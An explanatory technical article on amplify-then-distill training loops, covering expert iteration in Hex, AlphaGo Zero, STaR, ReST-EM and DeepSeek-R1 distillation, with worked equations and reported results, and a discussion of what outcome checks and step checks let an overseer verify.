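# Expert iteration and amplify-then-distill loops: turning checked reasoning into learned intuition

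## What is an amplify-then-distill loop?

An amplify-then-distill loop trains an AI model on the results of its slower, more careful work. The model first solves problems the long way, by searching ahead, writing out its reasoning or splitting a question into parts. A check sorts good results from bad, and training then adjusts the model so that it reaches the good ones more easily. The process then repeats, and the improved model can get further with the same slow methods. Researchers have built the loop in several forms. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for board games. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for questions that no person can judge unaided. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-taught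 reasoning, which applies the idea to language models that write out their steps.

The model in all three cases is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes in numbers that encode a board position or a piece of text and computes an output. One such run is called a forward pass. Training compares outputs with targets and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The network usually computes a policy, which Anthony and colleagues define as a distribution over the actions *a* available in a state *s*, written π(*a*|*s*). In a board game, the state is the position and the action is a move. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the model runs a forward pass for every token it writes.

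A language model does most of its learning before any loop begins. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. An amplify-then-distill loop combines these two sources by using extra computation on each question and then training the model on the results.

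### The general form

Write M(n) for the model after n rounds. One more round is

M(n+1) = Distill(Check(Amplify(M(n))))

Amplification means getting better answers from a model by doing more work on each question. For a game-playing network, the extra work is search. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) compares this search to the look-ahead that many human players do in their heads. A language model can write a trace, the reasoning that comes before its answer, or make many attempts at the same question. A person can also give parts of a question to several copies of the model. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so without the extra work the model performs just as it did before.

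Distillation preserves the gain from amplification by training a student, here the next version of the same model, to reproduce the slower process's results with less computation. A check between amplification and distillation determines which results the student learns from. An outcome check tests only the final result, such as whether an answer matches the reference or a game was won. In a step check, a person, a trained grader or a proof-checking program tests each step of the reasoning.

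In practice, the methods don't fit this formula neatly. In expert iteration, most of the checking happens within the search, which simulates games and favours moves that lead to wins. Iterated amplification has no external score. Christiano and colleagues describe its objective as implicit in how a person coordinates the copies of the model. OpenAI, where they worked, says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification starts without a direct signal for hard tasks and has to build one from easier tasks.

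According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast such a loop improves depends on two gaps. The first is between the current student and the slow process built around it, which limits how much the next student can gain by imitation. The second is between that limit and what the next student actually learns. A loop can therefore stall because the slow process stops producing better answers than the student, or because the network can't learn the better answers.

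### One round with 12 × 34

Suppose a language model, asked for 12 × 34 and made to answer at once, gives the right number one time in five. Allowed to write, it does much better:

12 × 4 = 48
12 × 30 = 360
48 + 360 = 408

That is the amplification. The model has turned one product it finds hard into two it finds easy and an addition.

An outcome check then compares 408 with the known answer and passes the example. A step check examines each of the three lines and passes them too. But the two checks can disagree. A model might have written 12 × 4 = 46 and 12 × 30 = 362, then added them correctly to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so an outcome check would let the trace into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues use an outcome check, on the stated assumption that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. That assumption is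 reasonable on average, but an outcome check does not test the individual steps.

What happens in the last stage depends on what the student has to reproduce. Call the question *x*, the trace *r* and the answer *y*. Distilling traces trains the student to write the reasoning and then the answer, so training lowers

−log p(*r*|*x*) − log p(*y*|*x*, *r*)

The first term falls as the student becomes more likely to write those three lines, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to answer 408 after them. Distilling only the answers removes the trace from the target, so the student is trained on 12 × 34 followed directly by 408, and training lowers only −log p(*y*|*x*).

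The first kind of student becomes more reliable at writing out long multiplication. It has to write every line each time, and a reader can follow every line. The second kind, if the training works, answers at once. Its answer is intuition in the narrow sense that the network gives it directly, without search or written steps.

This intuition lets the loop progress to harder problems. To compute 112 × 34, the second student can write 100 × 34 = 3,400, recall 12 × 34 = 408 in a single step, and add them to get 3,808. Calculating 12 × 34 took three lines in the first round and now takes one. Real training sets hold thousands of problems or more, because a student trained only on 12 × 34 could memorise the answer.

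Self-taught reasoning distils reasoning traces, while expert iteration in games and iterated amplification distil answers. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, the search runs 10,000 simulations for a move, but the network learns from well under a kilobyte of data about that move. Iterated amplification trains the model on pairs of questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues discard the breakdown into subquestions as an artifact of training, and write that the procedure the model learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training".

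Removing the intermediate steps can make a model less accurate. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to write out the steps reached perfect accuracy on arithmetic like that in their training data and did well on unfamiliar problems, while models that learned to predict the answers directly did neither. Some tasks are evidently easier than others to learn to do in a single forward pass.

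### Latent and composed competence

Suppose a model calculates the total dose in 34 tablets of 12 milligrams each and reports 418. If it wrote out its steps, someone can find the line where 12 × 4 became 58 and correct it. If it gave only the total, a reader who knows the right answer can see that the total is wrong but not which step to correct. The person or system that checks a model's work and decides what it trains on is called the overseer. Seeing the steps matters more to the overseer as the questions get harder. A calculator can check 12 × 34, but when no such check exists, the steps may be the only thing anyone can judge.

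This gives two kinds of ability. Composed competence is ability built from explicit steps, each of which someone could check. Latent competence is ability that a model acquired in pretraining and whose basis no overseer has seen spelled out. A language model that has read many multiplication tables may answer 408 because the fact, or some shortcut for finding it, is already in its weights. The overseer can look at the weights, but they are unlabeled numbers and can't be read the way a reasoning trace can.

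The loop complicates the distinction because it turns steps that someone could check into an ability that shows no steps. The result may count as composed because of its history, since every training example passed through a check, but we can't tell from an answer alone how the student now produces it. The student might carry out something like long multiplication inside the forward pass, it might have memorised the answer, or it might have found a shortcut that resembles neither.

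Another doubt is whether the loop creates the reasoning ability or draws on one the model already has. The written steps came from a pretrained model, and Zelikman and colleagues say that their method draws on the model's existing reasoning ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes much further, citing a model whose reasoning matched that of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. That seems too few to teach reasoning, so the work concludes that the model already had the ability and that fine-tuning taught it to set out its reasoning as explicit steps. It also concludes that no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied.

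The inference from 1,000 examples is persuasive for that case, but the general limit is harder to accept as stated, because expert iteration works without any pretraining. Anthony and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the board game Hex, so all of its skill came from the loop, and it ended up guiding a search that beat a former champion program. A language model starts with so much already stored that new skill is hard to tell from old. It is therefore unclear whether the loop blurs the line between composed and latent competence, and how anyone could tell which one a given answer relies on.

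The other question is whether checking the steps still controls what the student does after training. An overseer who approves the working for 12 × 34 has approved one example, but training on such examples changes the weights the student will use to answer 57 × 83 and many other questions. The checks would still govern those answers if the student learned exactly what the steps express and nothing else. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards the student for matching its targets regardless of how the student does so.

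### Thinking fast and slow

Anthony and colleagues took their title and much of their motivation from psychology. Dual-process theory divides human thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and conscious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the theory in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In a game, a good player's intuition picks out a few promising lines, and analysis explores them. Repeated study improves the intuition, which makes later analysis stronger. In expert iteration, the network plays the role of System 1 and tree search plays the role of System 2.

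The comparison is clear enough as a description of how much computation each kind of thinking uses. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) compares fast thinking to a single forward pass and slow thinking to tree search or a written chain of thought. It cautions that these are two modes of inference, and that how a system learns is a separate matter. A network can learn directly from fixed data or after running simulations. Distillation works the second way, because the outputs of slow inference become training data for fast inference.

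The psychological labels are a problem because they bundle several properties together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, object that nobody has shown consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability to vary together, as the two types require. In their best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people first think of 10 cents (the answer is 5). That response is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has made people start from another number. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains that it is also intentional, because it comes to mind only when someone means to solve the problem. The response therefore has one property from each system. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, cites similar criticism from the psychologists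 Keren and Schul that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Six either-or features allow 64 combinations, as *Dual Process Theory* notes, but under the typology people should show only two of them.

Defenders of dual-process theory, including Gordon Pennycook and Jonathan Evans, replied that it needs only one defining feature and never required the others to occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature with no connection to any other predicts nothing, and quoted passages in which the same defenders describe fast thinking as both effortless and unconscious. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, report continuing disagreement over whether the two types form coherent systems. They also describe a view that slow thinking is the repeated, conscious use of fast mechanisms rather than a separate faculty. Apart from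 the role of consciousness, this view fits the loop much better, because the loop's slow process consists largely of many calls to the fast network.

The objection matters in practice to an overseer because, in machines too, a slow process may not be open to inspection. A tree search is slow, but it leaves counts of how often it tried each move and no reasons that a person could read. A trace is slow and legible, but its reasons can be false. Roitman recalls early experiments by Wason and Evans in which people justified their choices with reasons that had not produced them. Writing at length does not prevent a language model from doing the same.

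## How does expert iteration turn search into a network's first choice of move?

Expert iteration trains a network on the visit counts from a tree search. Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to join the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of stones, White tries to join east and west, and exactly one of them can succeed. The experiments used a 9 × 9 board, which is small enough for a computer to play out a game very quickly.

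In their terms the slow process is the expert and the student is its apprentice. The algorithm has two set-up steps and a loop of four:

1. Start with a student policy, which can be random.
2. Build the first expert, a tree search that can consult this student.
3. Let the student play against itself and collect positions from its games.
4. Run the expert in each of those positions and record the result as a training target.
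5. Train a new student to predict the targets.
6. Build a new expert around the new student and return to step 3.

Step 4 takes most of the computing time, because the search is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations in training. The search finds strong moves one position at a time, and the network has to generalise from those positions to ones that haven't been searched.

Training a quick judgement on the result of a slow one is an old idea. The program in Samuel's (1959) *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It also looked a few moves ahead and carried the best reachable score back to the current position. When the two scores differed, the program adjusted its weights to bring the quick score closer to the look-ahead score. In a separate method, the program stored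 positions with their look-ahead scores. If a three-move look-ahead ended on a stored position, that score already covered three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. The student that recalls 12 × 34 while working out 112 × 34 gains in the same way.

### Inside the search

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by simulating many games from the current position. Each simulation first follows a path through a tree of positions that earlier simulations visited, using a formula to choose each move. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and plays random moves until the game ends. For each move *a* on the path, made in position *s*, the program then adds one to the visit count n(s,a) and adds the game's result to the total r(s,a). After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

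The formula for choosing a move inside the tree is

UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s,a))

The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few visits, and the constant *c* sets the weight of this term. Suppose the search has visited a position 1,000 times. It has won 220 of 400 simulations with move A, an average of 0.55, and 12 of 25 with move B, an average of 0.48. With *c* = 0.25, the value Anthony and colleagues used for plain search, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.61, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps losing, its average stays low while its second term shrinks, and the search returns to A.

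Plain search begins with no idea which of the 81 cells deserve attention. Expert iteration supplies one by adding a bonus based on the student's policy π̂:

UCT(s,a) + w π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

Anthony and colleagues set *w* to 100, which is close to the average number of simulations per available move. If the student gives a move a probability of 0.3, its bonus before the first visit is 30, far larger than the move's average result, which lies between 0 and 1. After 999 visits, the bonus falls to 0.03. The student's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, but the simulated games increasingly influence the final choice, so a bad first choice can lose its lead. It is harder for the search to correct a near-zero rating for a strong move, though it tries every move in the current position at least once.

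### What the student copies

The obvious target is the move the search chose, *a\**. Training then lowers −log π(a\*|s), as it would for any single correct answer. Earlier work on Atari games used this target, and the network fell well short of the search even after training on 800,000 moves. Anthony and colleagues proposed copying the whole distribution of visits instead, so that training lowers

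−Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s)

They trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its visits, using the same 100,000 positions. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the network trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visits. But the network trained on visits was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games.

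Training on the search's chosen move penalises different mistakes from training on its visit distribution. Take two positions, each with two sensible moves. In the first, the visits split 51% to 49%, so the moves are about equally good. In the second, they split 99% to 1%, so the less-visited move is probably a blunder. Suppose a student gives the less-visited move a probability of 0.9 in both positions. With the chosen move as the target, its loss is 2.30 in each case. With the visit distribution as the target, its loss is 1.23 in the first position and 2.28 in the second. The visit distribution therefore penalises the student more for favouring a probable blunder than for favouring one of two similar moves. It also suits the next round better, because the next search will use the student's probabilities for every move, including those the current search did not choose.

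### Results in Hex

The first student learned from plain search, which used no network. After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the student had gained 120 Elo points. It won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had imitated, which is too close to half to show that either was better. The student made one forward pass per move, while the search simulated 10,000 games. The student probably did not match these results by copying the search move for move, since its earlier version had missed the search's choice in almost half of the test positions. The match shows that the student played about as well as the search, but not that it would choose the same moves.

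Putting this student inside the search made a far larger difference. With equal numbers of simulations, the guided search won 97% of games against plain search. A conference reviewer of the paper by Anthony and colleagues objected that this comparison was unfair because consulting a network makes each simulation slower. According to the final paper, the network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the simulations of plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original version. So most of the guided search's advantage should remain when both searches have equal time.

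Anthony and colleagues also compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a method that trains a network directly on wins and losses, without search. Both started from the same network, but expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger play, with little variation between runs. They suggest that one reason is that the search covers many replies to each move, so its plans don't overfit to the current opponent. Over longer training, later students playing without search comfortably beat the search-based experts of earlier rounds, which is good evidence that the gains accumulate in the network.

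The final agent added a second output to the network, an estimate of who would win, and used it alongside random playouts. It beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion with hand-made routines for proving that some moves are inferior. With 10,000 simulations each, the agent won 75.3% of games. It still won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move, over six times as long as the agent took. The agent did not play MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board, because Anthony and colleagues could not install it.

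### Why the positions come from the student's games

The positions come from the student's games, even though the expert plays better, because a network that learns only from the expert's games sees only the positions that good play reaches. Its first mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The student acts, the expert labels each state the student reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains on these labels together with all earlier ones. Expert iteration, in the version that keeps its old data, is DAgger with an added step that improves the expert between rounds.

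Ross and colleagues give bounds on what imitation can cost. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. For plain imitation,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For the best student that DAgger produces, given enough rounds,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1)

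The symbol ε is an error rate on states that the students themselves visited, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With T = 50 and a 1% error rate, a student makes on average half a mistake per run over the expert's states. In the worst case a single mistake spoils all 50 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is T²ε. If the expert could recover from any mistake at once, *u* is 1 and the DAgger bound is 0.5 plus the constant. If a mistake would spoil all 50 steps even with the expert taking over, *u* is 50 and the bound is 25 plus the constant. DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where recovery is possible, such as steering a car in a racing game, which Ross and colleagues tested.

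The T² comparison doesn't fit Hex well, because a player can lose a game only once. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate the bound for plain imitation as the range of total reward times the number of steps times the error rate. For a 50-move game worth one point and a 1% error rate, that gives 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, no worse than DAgger's figure above. They also prove that the bound for plain imitation can grow linearly with the number of steps even when reward can be lost at every step. This result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a single student policy for all steps that can represent the expert, and training on the logarithmic loss. Under those conditions, consulting the expert on the student's own states brings no general improvement.

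A tree search with random playouts can choose different moves in the same position, and it makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert that sometimes acts at random and a student that tries to match the expert's error-free version. The number of examples the student needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task if it learns from fixed recordings, but polynomial growth is enough if it can query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself. In their experiments on arithmetic and word problems, querying worked much better than recordings when the expert was noisy and about as well when it wasn't. This is probably a better argument for step 3 than T² is, although nobody has shown that search errors in Hex follow this model.

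The Hex experiments don't show how much the student's own positions matter. The 120-point Elo gain came from training that used those positions but also four times as much data, and Anthony and colleagues report no run with that many positions from the expert's games. They also had a practical reason to use the student's positions, since a network generates games much faster than a search does.

### AlphaGo Zero and what stays in the search

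Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same loop independently for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built at the company DeepMind. By Anthony and colleagues' estimate, its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. A single network takes a position and returns move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, its prediction of the winner. The search has no random playouts. When it reaches a new position it takes the network's value as the result, and it chooses moves by average value plus a bonus of nearly the same form as in Hex:

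U(s,a) = c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the network's probability for the move and N its visit count. Write **π** for the search's visit distribution and *z* for the winner of the finished game, +1 or −1. Training then lowers

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to copy the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The two constants *c* are separate settings.

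AlphaGo Zero also had a check that the Hex agent lacked. Each new network, playing with search, had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training data. Samuel used a similar rule in his 1959 checkers program, where one copy learned while a second stayed fixed and adopted the first copy's scoring system only after losing to it. This kind of test checks the whole player's results but not the individual training targets, which depend partly on the network's own value estimates. If those estimates are wrong for a type of position, the error enters the visit counts and the next network learns it, and only the results of finished games, scored by the rules, can correct it.

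This correction is incomplete even in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares play learned this way with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp, and finds that the resulting players are strong but do not routinely make perfect moves. In Go, researchers have found strategies that beat superhuman programs.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move.

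The lower figure is impressive for a network playing without search. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144. The original AlphaGo's network alone was rated about 2,200, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). The loop had moved much skill into the weights. Even so, the network was rated 2,130 points lower without search than with it. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though no rating scale is reliable over such a large gap.

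The gap overstates what distillation failed to pass on. In training, the search had about 0.4 seconds per move, and in the rating games it had 5 seconds, so part of the difference is extra search that the network never had a chance to imitate. The rated search also used the final network, whereas that network had learned from searches built around its predecessors. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives figures that help separate these effects. Braun trained a small chess network from random weights for two and a half days, with search budgets that rose from 300 to 800 visits per move, and then rated it at several budgets:

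| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The whole gap is 1,593 points, and half of it appears within the first 100 searches. That is fewer searches than training ever used, so searching more during play than in training can't explain that half. After millions of games, the network had still not learned what a very short search adds.

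Part of the remainder comes from the design of the student. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to other games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a fixed set of Leela's search games. A better encoding of how the squares relate to one another made the student 83 Elo points stronger on the same data. They also found that the strength of the search that produced the games mattered much more than the kind of network that guided it, which made little difference.

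Another part may come from the training targets. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards, and games played with search reach different positions from games played without it. They took a released Leela network and trained it further on wins and losses from its own searchless games. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced mates in four moves from 77% to 81%. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the winning move second, so it was often close to solving them. But its overall playing strength barely changed after the further training. A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in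 actual games.

That training run lasted only about 2,000 steps, and a longer one might do more, but so far better targets seem to recover only a small part of the gap. The rest is more likely due to the fact that a search can examine thousands of positions before choosing a move, while a forward pass does a fixed amount of computation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that this computation can include some look-ahead. The remaining gap is acceptable in game programs because they keep searching during play, and the network's first choice only has to be good enough to guide the search.

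## How does the loop work when the steps are written reasoning?

In self-taught reasoning, written traces take the place of the tree search. Zelikman and colleagues built STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. One round goes as follows:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and a training question, and let it write a trace and an answer.
2. Keep the trace if the answer matches the reference.
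3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and ask again. Keep the new trace if it reaches that answer.
4. Remove the hints from the saved examples, as if the model had solved every question unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.

The newly trained model writes the traces for the next round, but each round of training restarts from the original weights to limit overfitting. Without the hints in step 3, questions the model fails would contribute nothing to its training, and the loop would end when the model stopped solving new questions.

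On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5%. The same model trained on the answers alone reached 60.0%, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% after similar answer-only training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, against 5.8% for answer-only training. On adding numbers with up to five digits, STaR scored 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for answer-only training. This comparison somewhat favours STaR, because it drew 10,000 problems from a larger pool in every round, while the other model trained on 10,000 in total.

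The hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5% but made little difference on GSM8K, where hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions. When the task was adding numbers, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to do well on one length before it improved on the next.

The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

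### Right answers with bad reasons

An outcome check catches bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer. In written addition, a mistake in the working almost always makes the total wrong. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a blind guess passes one time in five. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. On average, 12 of the guesses will be right, so 12 of the 52 traces that pass, or 23%, will lack sound reasoning.

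Zelikman and colleagues published examples of such traces from their own runs. In one, the question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". The answer is right, but the observation about squirrels, though true, doesn't support it. Other traces restate the question as a reason. In one experiment, some hints remained in the training examples, and the model learned that the hinted answer is always correct. Asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports and then answered "train station", which was the reference answer.

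Zelikman and colleagues tried an alternative to hints: sampling more attempts at higher temperatures, which make a model depart more often from its most probable next token. Right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common. The resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither hints nor extra sampling, and the written reasoning drifted into nonsense. Extra attempts make a lucky right answer more likely. If a model can only guess on a five-option question, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one trace that passes.

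### Why filtering is a policy gradient

The rule of keeping only correct traces can be derived from the goal of answering correctly more often. Write *o* for a complete output (the trace and the answer together), and let the reward R(o) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's chance of getting a given question right is

J = Σₒ p(o) R(o)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. Because ∇p(o) equals p(o) ∇log p(o),

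∇J = Σₒ p(o) R(o) ∇log p(o)

This sum is an average over the model's own outputs, so sampling from the model gives an estimate of it. For a failed output, R(o) is 0, so the term is 0. For a correct output, the term is ∇log p(o), the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that output moves the weights. Fine-tuning on the correct outputs therefore follows the policy gradient, the standard name for ∇J.

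Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation to this. It uses one trace per question, close to the model's most probable one, instead of sampling traces in proportion to their probability. It also takes many training steps on the same batch, so the later steps update a model that has changed since it wrote the traces.

The derivation also shows a limit of the outcome check. Suppose that, for some question, a model writes a sound and correct trace with probability 0.15, a faulty trace with the right answer with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise. If training fits the filtered outputs perfectly, those probabilities become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Accuracy rises from 20% to 100%, but among correct answers, sound traces are still only three times as likely as faulty ones. Within a single question, both kinds of trace earn the same reward, so any improvement in this ratio has to come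 from elsewhere, such as other questions where the same faulty habit leads to a wrong answer.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, proved that two forms of distillation follow the same direction when the teacher is ideal. Their ideal teacher is the current model with its probabilities shifted towards correct outputs:

q(o) = p(o) exp(R(o)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β means a stronger shift. In the proof, any constant that multiplies ∇log p(o) drops out because ∇log p(o) averages to zero over the model's own outputs.

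- Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs follows the average of ∇log p(o) under q. Rewritten as an average under p, each term has the weight exp(R(o)/β)/Z. Since R is 0 or 1, exp(R/β) equals 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)R. The constant 1 drops out, which leaves ∇J times (e^(1/β) − 1)/Z.
- Distilling towards the teacher on the student's own outputs lowers the average of log(p(o)/q(o)), which equals log Z − R(o)/β. The constant log Z drops out, which leaves ∇J times 1/β.

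Both multipliers are positive, so all three updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. As β approaches zero, the ideal teacher produces only correct outputs, which is what STaR's filter selects.

The theorem covers one question at a time. Across many questions, fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs gives more weight to questions the model rarely solves. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 9.4 for a question the model solves 10% of the time and 1.1 for one it solves 90% of the time. A real teacher may also be far from ideal. In tests on Qwen3 models, Adhinarta and colleagues found that self-distillation updates often pointed away from the policy gradient on new problems.

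### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the filter at a larger scale and dropped the hints. Its method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step collects outputs from a fixed model and weights them by reward, and the second fits a new model to the weighted outputs. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this means sampling outputs, discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest.

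Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, at a temperature of 0.7. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. For programming problems from the APPS dataset, they sampled 64 solutions each and checked them with software tests. Like STaR, the method retrains from the original model each round. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, the resulting model did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training set.

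Google's PaLM 2 models' test scores rose by about 6 percentage points on both sets. Training on the models' own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even with one solution per problem in each case. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

Singh and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with high-temperature sampling and had used hints to avoid it. Both findings may well be right for their own settings. Singh and colleagues used stronger models, and a MATH answer is much harder to guess than one of five options, so repeated sampling should produce fewer traces that reach the right answer by luck. A hint removes that protection because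 the model can copy the answer.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its small students

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model's outputs likelier when an automatic check passes them. Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, it replaces the training data continually as the model changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of 16 outputs per question and gives each the score

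A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training makes the failures less likely, so they also affect the weights here. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, starting from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. The rewards depended on the final result and the output format, but not on the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The written reasoning grew longer and began to include rechecking and changes of approach, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

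To make R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and then ran one large round of STaR-style filtering. The partly trained model wrote several outputs per question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, fine-tuned on the combined set, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

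This filter checked a little more than the outcome. It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some questions, another DeepSeek model compared the output with the reference answer, and a sample of its instructions covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But a readable trace can still contain unsound reasoning, and for most of the mathematics and code the test was still whether the result was right.

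DeepSeek then distilled the traces into smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families by training them on the 800,000 examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives their sizes as 1.5 to 70 billion weights. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that these students outperform the small models it tried training directly with reinforcement learning.

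A likely reason is that a weak model rarely writes good reasoning traces to train on, while a strong teacher can supply them. Singh and colleagues had seen the same pattern with PaLM 2. The smaller model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on saved traces has the weakness that DAgger was meant to fix, since in use the student has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher supplies a target for every token. Training lowers

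Σₜ D( student(· | x, o₍<t₎), teacher(· | x, o₍<t₎) )

Here *x* is the question, o₍<t₎ is everything the student has written before token *t*, and D measures the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. Suppose the student, working on 12 × 34, writes 12 × 4 = 46. If the teacher gives nearly all its probability to 48 at that point, training makes 46 less likely. The teacher's later predictions are based on the student's text, including the error, so they can also train the student to notice and correct the mistake.

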